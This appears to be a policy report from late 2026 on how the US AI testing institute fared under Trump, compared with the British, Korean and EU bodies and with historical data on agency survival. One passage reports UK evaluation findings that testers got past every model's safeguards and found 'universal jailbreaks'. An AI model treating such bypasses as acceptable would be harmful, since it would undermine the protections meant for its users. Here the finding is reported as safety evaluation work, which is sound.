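The institute's funding was more stable than its leadership. Its $10 million for fiscal year 2026 matched each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop, so the change of president did not reduce its basic budget. The institute also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology, so Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million.

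Officials in both the White House and Congress thought CAISI needed more resources. At the House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, suggested a budget of about $100 million a year.

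In August, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News, Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This is some evidence that at least one developer saw value in a government tester, although a developer risks fairly little by supporting a body that cannot compel it to do anything.

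### The accord, the new name and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump held a White House lunch for AI industry leaders. They signed a set of voluntary commitments that the administration calls the White House accord. According to TechRadar, the companies agreed to evaluate their models internally, accept independent external audits and have their boards oversee the work.

Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep their promises. The accord also makes the institute's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if companies are also setting up their own evaluations or hiring outside firms. A company can limit what an outside firm sees or stop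 using it.

After the lunch, Trump signed the order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order described the new term as a better match for the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The order uses it for the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, although officials had 60 days to develop a possible new definition.

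Agencies acted quickly. By 30 September 2026, NIST had given a page it first published in 2017 its new title, *Super intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, and Reuters was using that name by 12 October. The June 2025 renaming came with a new list of tasks, whereas this one seems to have followed from a government-wide change of vocabulary.

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group led from the White House, and put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge. The Force has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend what the government should do. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report security breaches. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

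The Force was also created by executive action. A 120-day term that began in October would end around February 2027, though the charter allows the administration to extend the work or transfer it elsewhere. A deadline is useful for a group that only writes recommendations, but it would be a problem if the Force made promises to companies. A developer that stopped a training run in December because of an assurance from the Force would need to know who would honor it in March.

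The Force's work overlaps with CAISSI's on security and standards, and Clayton has much better access to the president than an acting director inside NIST. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's frame AI safety as a matter of national security that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

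### Senior staff move closer to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, whose names are not public, to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. An unnamed White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

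The move may have begun much earlier. An unnamed senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly with him six months before, around April. If that is right, the commerce secretary offered to share control at about the time Burns lost his job, and the White House did not simply take the institute from an unwilling department.

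According to an Associated Press story of 8 November, CAISSI officials were reporting informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The Information's sources were described as serving officials, so they were probably different people, and the two stories support each other. Neither story establishes that the three officials have moved. CAISSI formally remained part of NIST.

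An informal reporting line can matter more than a formal one, partly because it is hard to see. If the White House overruled CAISI by written order, Congress could ask for the order and a journalist might obtain it, but a phone call from a White House official asking for a report to be delayed may leave no record.

Around the end of October, the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September after a public records lawsuit. The Information first reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

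Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence, and perhaps more money. The events of 2026 give the second view some support. CAISI's tests had little influence on the Mythos and Fable decision, and the people who did have influence were in or near the White House. Kratsios, who would supervise some of the staff under the reported plan, had told Congress in July that the institute needed more resources.

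A tester who reports to Kratsios might persuade the president to act on a dangerous result that would have gone unread at NIST. This would help with a pause if the president was willing to support one, but would be of little use if he disagreed, because the tester could not easily take the finding to the public.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Trump still controls the executive branch. From January, the new majorities can hold hearings and demand documents, and Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. But with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. They can make it more embarrassing for the administration to keep CAISSI's reports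 private, but they probably can't pass a law forcing it to publish them if Trump opposes it.

### How much of the institute has lasted?

The institute has survived as a formal body through three names and two presidents. It is still inside NIST, and its basic budget has not fallen. A reported plan would move its senior staff to the White House. If that happens, the office could remain on NIST's organization chart but do much less work.

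The institute has kept part of its mandate. It still makes voluntary agreements, tests models and writes guidance, as it did under Biden. But safety is no longer its stated aim, and the NSA now decides which models have dangerous cyber capabilities. Someone who mainly wants to keep a skilled group of testers in government could be fairly satisfied with this, but someone who wanted an institute whose job was to warn the public would not be.

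Operational independence is the weakest of the three. The White House removed a director, apparently for reasons unrelated to his work, and the institute has reportedly lost its freedom to publish reviews of American models. The evidence is uneven, since the accounts of the publication halt and the new reporting lines all rely on unnamed sources. But the White House has not publicly denied them, and Congress has asked about the missing reports.

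The institute may have seemed independent in 2024 partly because nobody in power had yet had a strong reason to interfere. It had no legal protection under Biden either, and it is not known to have published any finding that his administration wanted to keep quiet.

Much of the loss came within one presidency. Trump took office in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration changed the institute's name and mission but mostly left its testing alone. The removal of Burns, the reported halt to publication and the closer ties to the White House all came between April and November 2026. A study that only checked whether the institute survived the change of president would miss these later changes.

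The most likely explanation is that the institute's subject became more important. In 2025, few senior officials had much reason to care what a small office at NIST thought of an AI model. By the summer of 2026, models could find serious flaws in widely used software, and a test result could affect national security and very large companies. A result bad enough to justify a pause would give the White House an even stronger reason to step in.

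## How long do US bodies created without a statute usually last?

US agencies that presidents created by executive order between 1946 and 1995 lasted about nine years on average. Those that department heads created lasted about twelve years, and those that Congress created lasted nearly eighteen. These averages come from *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002). The true lifespans are longer, because many of the agencies were still operating when the data ended in 1997.

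A body that lasts nine years will normally go through at least one change of president, so its survival depends a good deal on how later presidents treat it.

### Agencies end more often than scholars once thought

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies in his data had ended. Among those that already existed in 1923, about 15 percent had ended. He concluded that agencies were very durable, though not immortal.

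Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Kaufman's method misses agencies that were both created and closed in the fifty years between his two lists. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, appears on neither. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable.

Lewis instead used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies, to list those created between 1946 and 1997. He found 426, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

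### The risk rises under a president from the other party

Lewis measured the danger to an agency by its hazard rate, which is roughly the probability that an agency will end in a given year if it has survived until then. In mathematical terms, for an agency of age *t*:

h(t) = limit, as Δt approaches 0, of Pr(the agency ends between t and t + Δt, given that it is alive at t) / Δt

His data contain 251 endings over about 6,500 years of agency life, so the average risk was just under 4 percent a year.

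He then estimated that having a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created raised that risk by about 67 percent. A new administration raised it by only about a quarter, and that estimate was statistically weak, so a change of party seems to matter more than a change of president alone.

If an agency faces a 4 percent risk of being terminated each year under a friendly president, it has about an 85 percent chance of surviving a four-year term. Under an unfriendly president, the risk is 6.7 percent a year, and the chance of surviving the term falls to about 76 percent. Most agencies would still survive, so it is not very surprising that the AI Safety Institute outlived Biden's presidency.

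The risk was also about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Under divided government, an agency's defenders are more likely to control at least one branch. The risk rose most, more than tripling, when unified control passed from one party to the other.

Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, although Kaufman had found no difference. Lewis says statutory bodies last longer because closing them takes legislation and because they are better at winning support on the congressional committees that oversee and fund them.

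The US institute began in November 2023 under a Democratic president and a Republican House. By 2025 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. On Lewis's estimates, an unfriendly president and unified government would together roughly triple the risk to such a body. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 should reduce that risk, even if they pass no law about the institute.

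One of Lewis's examples resembles the institute's situation. Under President Eisenhower, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions to two other agencies. The bureau had angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices, and a conservative farm lobby had long opposed it. Someone could still forecast cotton prices afterward, but the office that had built a reputation for doing so no longer existed.

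### The first few years are not the safest

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked whether agencies become safer with age. One older theory held that they do, because they gradually win loyal supporters. Another implied that an agency is safest at birth, when the coalition that created it is still in power.

Carpenter and Lewis proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of closure starts low, rises, and then falls. Politicians don't know at first whether a new agency will be competent and loyal, and they learn mainly from rare events such as scandals and visible failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, it makes sense for them to wait for more evidence. The risk should rise as that evidence comes in, then fall because the agencies that remain are mostly the ones politicians are content to keep.

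They tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones, and found that 227 had ended. The risk of ending did rise and then fall, but it is less clear when it peaked. The peak is at about five years in their simplest graph and at twelve in their conclusion. In another of their models, the risk in the second year was statistically indistinguishable from the risk in the fifth.

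The institute turned three in November 2026, so it may still be approaching the years when it is most likely to be shut down. Its survival so far is only modest evidence that it will last.

The study also found that, other things being equal, an agency created by a department's order faced about a third less risk than one created by an executive order, and a statutory body faced about two-thirds less risk than one created by an executive order. This is mildly encouraging for the institute, which the Commerce Department created. Perhaps a department's order attracts less attention from the next president.

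Agencies were less likely to be closed when the government was running a large deficit, which Carpenter and Lewis attribute to the short-term cost of closing them. Closing an office with a budget of $10 million would cost very little, so a deficit would probably give the institute less protection.

### Presidents create bodies they can control

Howell and Lewis studied 425 agencies and found that presidents and their appointees had created more than half of them. The table leaves out 30 agencies that began with reorganization plans, which presidents submitted to Congress under a procedure that ended in the 1980s.

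| | Created by Congress | Created by executive order | Created by department order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agencies | 180 | 43 | 172 |
| Average years lasted, by 1997 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Have their own line in the budget | 70.8% | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | 31.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaders must have certain qualifications | 41.3% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Leaders must come from both parties | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |

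None of the 215 agencies created by executive or department order gave its political appointees a fixed term. The White House removed Collin Burns from the institute after four days, which was unusually fast, but his lack of protection from removal was normal for this kind of body.

The difference in lifespan does not prove that a statute makes a body last. Presidents may create different kinds of bodies than Congress does, and Howell and Lewis found evidence of this. Presidents were more likely to act alone when Congress was too sharply divided to pass laws easily. A body created in those conditions may start with fewer supporters in Congress, and might not have lasted long even with a statute.

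For example, in 1941 Franklin Roosevelt created the Fair Employment Practices Commission to investigate racial discrimination in defense industries. Congress was not close to passing a civil rights law, so the realistic alternative was no commission. The commission had no power to prosecute anyone, and a bill to establish it by statute and strengthen its powers died in committee.

Some bodies created by executive order have become permanent, including the National Security Agency and the Peace Corps. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps after Republicans had dismissed the idea. By the time Congress considered giving it a statute, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and closing it would have meant a fight with its supporters.

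### Which executive orders do later presidents revoke?

An agency can outlast the order that led to its creation, as the institute did, so the survival of orders is a separate question. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) examined orders issued from 1937 to 2013. She argued that an order's survival depends on the conditions in which it was issued and on later politics. A president who faces a hostile Congress tends to issue more moderate orders, which give a successor less reason to revoke them.

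*Executive Action That Lasts*, a later article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, extends her data to January 2021 and covers nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had revoked only about a quarter of them. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those creating medals, about 11 percent were revoked by the end of the next full presidential term. The chance of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the party of the president who issued the order had controlled Congress.

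These figures make revocation look rarer and more routine than it is when an order is politically contested. Many old orders stay in force because nobody has a reason to cancel them, and many revocations only clear out orders that are no longer in use. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House called obsolete or inactive. They make up about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on his first day back in office was atypical and was not a cleanup of this kind.

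The effects of an order can also last after a president revokes it. In 2015 Obama ordered the recall of certain armored vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had given to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the supply of military equipment to police did not change, partly because officials had destroyed recalled equipment. Presidents revoked 21 percent of orders whose results are hard to undo, such as selling land or moving property, compared with 30 percent of other orders.

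A pause in AI development would be fairly easy to undo. A company that kept its chips, staff and model weights could restart training soon after a new president cancelled the order imposing the pause.

### What the survival figures leave out

Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it only changed its name or moved as a whole into a larger agency. If its functions continued elsewhere, he counted it as ended only when its name, location and functions had all changed. By that rule, the AI Safety Institute survived its renaming in June 2025 because it stayed inside NIST.

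The figures therefore measure whether an agency formally survived, and are much weaker evidence of whether it kept its mandate or operated independently. Lewis notes that the share of agencies that ended could be higher if it included those whose missions had changed beyond recognition. Carpenter and Lewis likewise counted an agency as alive if politicians had cut its budget until it could do almost nothing, though they thought this was rare and often led to formal closure anyway.

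The institute might not qualify for these datasets, because Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the government directory. The institute is a small technical office with no regulatory power, so it has something in common with each of these groups. The data also end in 1997, before the sharper party divisions of recent decades. The direction of the findings probably still applies, but a precise forecast based on them would be unreliable.

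### White House review of regulations

Since 1981 presidents have required federal agencies to send draft regulations to the White House for review before issuing them. Reagan introduced the system by executive order and told agencies to weigh the costs of new rules against their benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) does most of the reviewing. Congress created it by statute in 1980 to control government paperwork, but its power to hold up a draft regulation comes from the president's orders.

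Congress tried to stop the reviews by cutting off funding. Howell and Lewis recount that it moved to cut OIRA's funding in 1986 and relented after winning what it thought were concessions. The conflict continued, and George H. W. Bush shifted the reviews to a Council on Competitiveness under Vice President Dan Quayle. In 1992 the House voted to cut funding for the council's staff, but the Senate restored it after Bush threatened a veto.

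Clinton abolished the council in 1993 and replaced Reagan's order with his own, but he and every president since have kept the reviews. In 2025 Trump extended them to agencies that earlier presidents had left out, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

The system has lasted more than forty years because it is useful to whoever is president. Presidents want to know what agencies are about to do and to be able to stop them. Republicans have often used the reviews to reduce regulation and Democrats to shape it, but neither party has had much reason to give up the power.

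### The Committee on Foreign Investment

Gerald Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order in 1975, when members of Congress were worried about oil-exporting countries buying American companies. The committee brought together officials from several departments to monitor foreign investment. It could not block a deal, and it met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

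In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild, Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. Reagan assigned the committee to review such takeovers. Congress wrote the committee itself into law in 2007, and in 2018 it extended the reviews to some smaller investments and property deals.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) lasted thirteen years on an executive order alone, under presidents of both parties, but it did little then that anyone would have wanted to stop. Congress later gave it power over companies. Even now, only the president can formally prohibit a deal. The committee reviews deals in confidence, negotiates conditions with the companies and refers the hardest cases to the president. It constrains foreign buyers and gives the president another way to act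 against them.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. Its members, government officials and private experts, would examine major cyber incidents and publish what had gone wrong. In 2024 the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese hack of senior US officials' email accounts, and called the company's security culture inadequate.

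In January 2025, soon after Trump took office, the department dismissed the board's members, who were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The board still had its legal basis, because Trump had not revoked the order behind it, but it had nobody to finish the investigation. The AI Safety Institute, by contrast, stayed open that month even though it lost the order behind much of its work.

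The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees at once, so the board's report on Microsoft may not have caused the dismissals. But the new administration did not think the board useful enough to exempt, even though it was investigating one of the most serious hacks of American networks.

### Does the body serve the president or constrain him?

A president who closed White House review would lose control over his own agencies, and one who disbanded CFIUS would lose help dealing with foreign buyers. The president lost much less by dismissing the cyber board. The board mainly produced public reports, which could embarrass a large American company or a government department whether or not the president wanted that.

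Other differences may also have mattered. The cyber board's members served part-time, so the department could disable it with a letter. Career officials do much of the work at OIRA and CFIUS and can keep working when the president changes. The cyber board was less than four years old, while the other two had been running for decades. Three cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The explanations probably reinforce one another, since a president has more reason to give permanent staff to a body that is useful to him.

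Outside supporters can also protect a body. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical study, argues that a president's action can last if it strengthens the groups that favor it and so weakens later opposition. The Peace Corps fits this argument well, but the cyber board's work helped many organizations a little, and few of them would have fought for it.

The US institute does some work of each kind. Its private tests of models for the administration and its assessments of Chinese systems give the president information he can use, much as CFIUS does. Its published findings about American models are closer to the cyber board's work. In 2026 the testing and the reports on Chinese models continued while the public reports on American models reportedly stopped, which fits this division.

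The institute also has industry supporters, including OpenAI, that might help it survive another change of president. But some of them would probably stop supporting it if it called for a pause.

An institute that publicly called for a pause would closely resemble the cyber board. Its call would constrain some of the country's most valuable companies and put the president under pressure to act or to explain why he had not. An institute that only advised the president in private would be more like CFIUS and would probably last longer, but a developer would then have to predict what the president would do with the advice.

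## How have AI institutes in other countries fared when governments changed?

Like the United States, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without a statute. Labour took over from the Conservatives eight months later. The institute has since gained money and influence, and it still publishes its findings. South Korea's institute received a legal basis soon after it opened, and kept it when the presidency changed hands in June 2025. The EU's AI Office began with an executive decision, but it now helps the European Commission enforce a law that lets the Commission take a model off the market.

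### Labour keeps a Conservative institute

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announced the British institute in October 2023 and said in the same speech that he had no plans for new laws on AI. "How can we write laws for something we don't understand?" he asked, according to Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak reveals UK will establish world’s first AI safety institute*. The institute was supposed to supply some of that understanding. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", partly because developers had no common standard for their own safety research.

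Labour won the July 2024 election with a plan for more AI regulation. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The new government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would have required an act of Parliament.

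Neither promise has produced a law. More than a year after the election, the government had not introduced a bill, which LabourList attributed to competing priorities. More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed a call for stricter rules, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that the campaign's organizers urged the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to resist pressure from the United States.

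Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026, and the bill made no progress under him either. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government also rejected a "kill switch" for AI models in an emergency. Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, but without government support it had little chance of becoming law.

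The institute therefore has the same weak legal foundation as its American counterpart, and a minister can change it without asking Parliament.

### From safety to security

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, used that freedom on 14 February 2025 to rename the UK institute the AI Security Institute, almost four months before Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. Kyle wanted the institute to focus on AI risks that affect national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

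Outsiders took this as a change of direction. TechRadar titled its article *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory signaled a turn toward military uses of AI.

The institute's later work suggests that its mandate narrowed less than the critics feared. In December 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of research. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* lists findings on hacking, biology, chemistry and early signs of abilities that could let a model act autonomously. Testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique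 that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

The institute avoided presenting the report as policy recommendations, which probably makes its publication easier for ministers to accept because they can welcome the evidence without having to take any particular action.

### Six times the American budget, or eight?

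Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American one and more than three times the staff. In November the Associated Press put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

Most of the gap comes from the American figure. Transformer counted about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan, while the Associated Press counted only the $10 million that the institute receives each year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the British budget at about £66 million a year. At the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that is about $89 million:

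- $89 million ÷ $15 million ≈ 5.9
- $89 million ÷ $10 million ≈ 8.9

The Associated Press's ratio would fit a slightly lower British figure of about £60 million. The $10 million is the better guide to what the American institute can count on, because the loan will run out.

The British institute may also be able to plan further ahead. Mint reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. In the October 2026 Budget the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, but it is unclear how many years this covers.

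The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the increase "a welcome win". HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presented the spending as good for business, saying that managing AI risks would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. A later government that wanted to cut the institute would face objections from some of the companies it was trying to attract.

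### Influence in London, dependence on Washington

The British institute has no regulatory powers, but companies and officials appear to use its work. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from its American counterpart. The British institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI.

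Leung's two jobs put the institute about as close to the head of government as the reported move would put American staff to the White House. That closeness has not stopped the British institute from publishing. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute had briefed him by letter on the growing risks. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

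The letter was unusually blunt for a government body. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its warning that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems. The warning concerned where AI was heading, and Burnham did not call for a halt in response. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, proposed an international agreement for 2027, and asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute.

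On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports. Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier, but it is not clear whether the call influenced the decision.

The letter is good evidence that the institute can publish bad news when the prime minister wants it published, but much weaker evidence that it could do so against his wishes, since it has no legal protection. Neither Labour prime minister is known to have had to decide whether to block such a publication.

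The British institute also needs the American government's cooperation, because American companies build most of the models it tests. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the most advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed testing by 12 October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British statute could have made the institute more secure at home, but it could not have prevented the American block.

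The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced other plans that day, including possible rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### South Korea gives its institute a legal basis

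South Korea's science ministry opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. Asia Business Daily had reported the plan in *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. On 26 December the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, whose Article 12 covers the institute.

The institute was already open before the act, though some summaries credit the act with establishing it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the act called on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" several bodies, including an institute to study AI safety risks. On that description, the law requires somebody to do the work but leaves the minister considerable choice about how to organize it.

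South Korea's AI Basic Act had support from both sides of a divided assembly. It merged 12 bills by opposition members, 5 by ruling-party members and 2 joint bills, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The assembly passed it less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had declared martial law earlier that month.

Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the presidency in June 2025. The act that gives the institute its legal basis did not take effect until January 2026. Lee's party had a majority in the assembly and could have repealed Article 12, but many of the people who wrote the act came from that party, so he had little reason to repeal it.

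His government kept the institute. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* (2025) describes a draft decree of November 2025 that included rules for designating and operating the institute. The assembly amended the act in October 2025 and January 2026. The article list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) shows that lawmakers renamed the president's AI committee and added articles on other research institutes, but left Article 12 in place with the same title.

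The government took a lighter approach to the rest of the act. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) said that in drafting the decree it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", and it planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines. The article on the institute did not prevent this, because the ministry decides how strictly to enforce companies' duties. The article gives little indication of how much testing the institute does or how freely it can publish.

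The ministry, unlike the institute, has some power over developers. It can order suspensions when companies break the law, according to ECIPE's *Korea's new AI law not Brussels progeny*. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* says the duty to ensure safety would apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and met criteria set by the minister. Biden used almost the same compute threshold for his reporting requirement.

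A suspension is a response to a breach of the law, so it might not help if a company had complied with every duty and the institute still thought its next model too dangerous to train. The safety duty also applies only once the system reaches 10²⁶ operations, and much of the training may be over by then.

### The EU AI Office and the power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office before the EU had adopted its AI Act. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office inside the Commission's department for digital policy, under that department's annual management plan. Much of the staff would come from the same department. The Commission told the office to investigate possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, and also to promote the use of AI and help European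 companies compete.

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision and can revise that decision, so the arrangement is legally close to the American one. But the AI Act gives enforcement powers to the Commission, and specifies that references in the Act to the AI Office mean the Commission. If the Commission dissolved the office, it would keep those powers but need other staff to use them.

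Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate models. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A company that refuses may face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office prepares these decisions, and the Commission makes them.

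None of these powers expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run. The act largely excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could still discourage training by warning that it would block sales of the finished model. The warning would matter to a company that wanted European customers, but much less to one that planned to use the model privately to speed up its own research.

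The EU's AI Office has not faced a change of government comparable to the one in Washington. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who signed the 2024 decision creating the office, left that September, but Ursula von der Leyen remained Commission president after the European elections. Nobody yet knows how the office would fare under a president who opposed the AI Act.

### Why did the British and American institutes diverge?

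The table compares the four bodies as of early December 2026.

| | Legal basis | Change of government faced | Mandate kept | Freedom to publish | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Ministers' decision, no statute | Conservative to Labour, July 2024 | Mostly, with more focus on security | Publishes critical findings, with no legal protection | None |
| Korean institute | Ministry's decision, then the AI Basic Act | New president from the opposition, June 2025 | In law, yes | Unclear | None; the ministry can order suspensions |
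| EU AI Office | Commission's decision, with powers from the AI Act | New Commission under the same president, December 2024 | Yes, and expanded | Under the Commission's internal rules | Through the Commission, over models on the market |
| US institute | Commerce Department's decision, no statute | Democratic to Republican, January 2025 | In part | Reportedly halted for American models | None |

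The attitude of the incoming government probably matters more than an institute's legal basis, which cannot explain why the British institute has fared better than the American one, since neither has a statute. Labour wanted stricter rules than the Conservatives who had founded the British institute, and Lee's party had helped write the Korean act. Trump, by contrast, came into office intending to undo Biden's AI policy. The British and Korean institutes have both survived a change of party, but neither has faced a government hostile to its purpose.

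National interest may also play a part. A damaging report on an American model embarrasses a company that the White House regards as a national asset. The same report does less political harm to a British prime minister, and gives him a reason to be consulted about a technology that other countries largely control. But Britain has its own stake in the industry, since Google DeepMind is based in London.

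The British institute has more influence than the American one partly because it has more money. With three times the staff, it can test more models and find more flaws, which gives companies a reason to keep working with it. But its budget is partly a result of political support, since both British governments chose to fund it. A larger budget would not have prevented the Trump administration from telling the American institute to stop publishing.

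The effect of civil-service norms is harder to assess. Permanent officials run most of the British government, and ministers bring in relatively few political appointees, so suddenly removing a technical director like Collin Burns would be more unusual in Britain. This may protect the institute's routine work, but Labour has had little reason to interfere with the institute, so the norms have not been tested much.

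Legal basis explains which of these bodies can compel a company to act. Legislators gave the European Commission and the Korean ministry binding powers. The British institute has political support, a large budget and the prime minister's attention, but after more than two years of Labour government it still cannot require a company to hand over a model.

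## When would developers have reason to believe a promised pause call?

A developer would have reason to believe an institute's promise to call for a pause if it expected the institute to keep its mandate and make the call when the danger came, and expected the government to make rival developers comply. Any of these three conditions could fail, so the chance that all of them hold may be low even if no single failure is likely.

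*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. That belief is reasonable only if the promiser can keep the promise and will still want to when doing so has serious downsides. A president can easily promise a pause, but whoever is in office when the pause is called has to deal with falling share prices, angry companies and the fear of losing a technological lead to China.

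### Promises that look worse when the time comes

Governments can break sensible promises without being foolish or dishonest. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains this with houses on a flood plain. It may be best for society if nobody builds there, and the government can try to discourage building by promising never to pay for dams. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government ends up building the dams.

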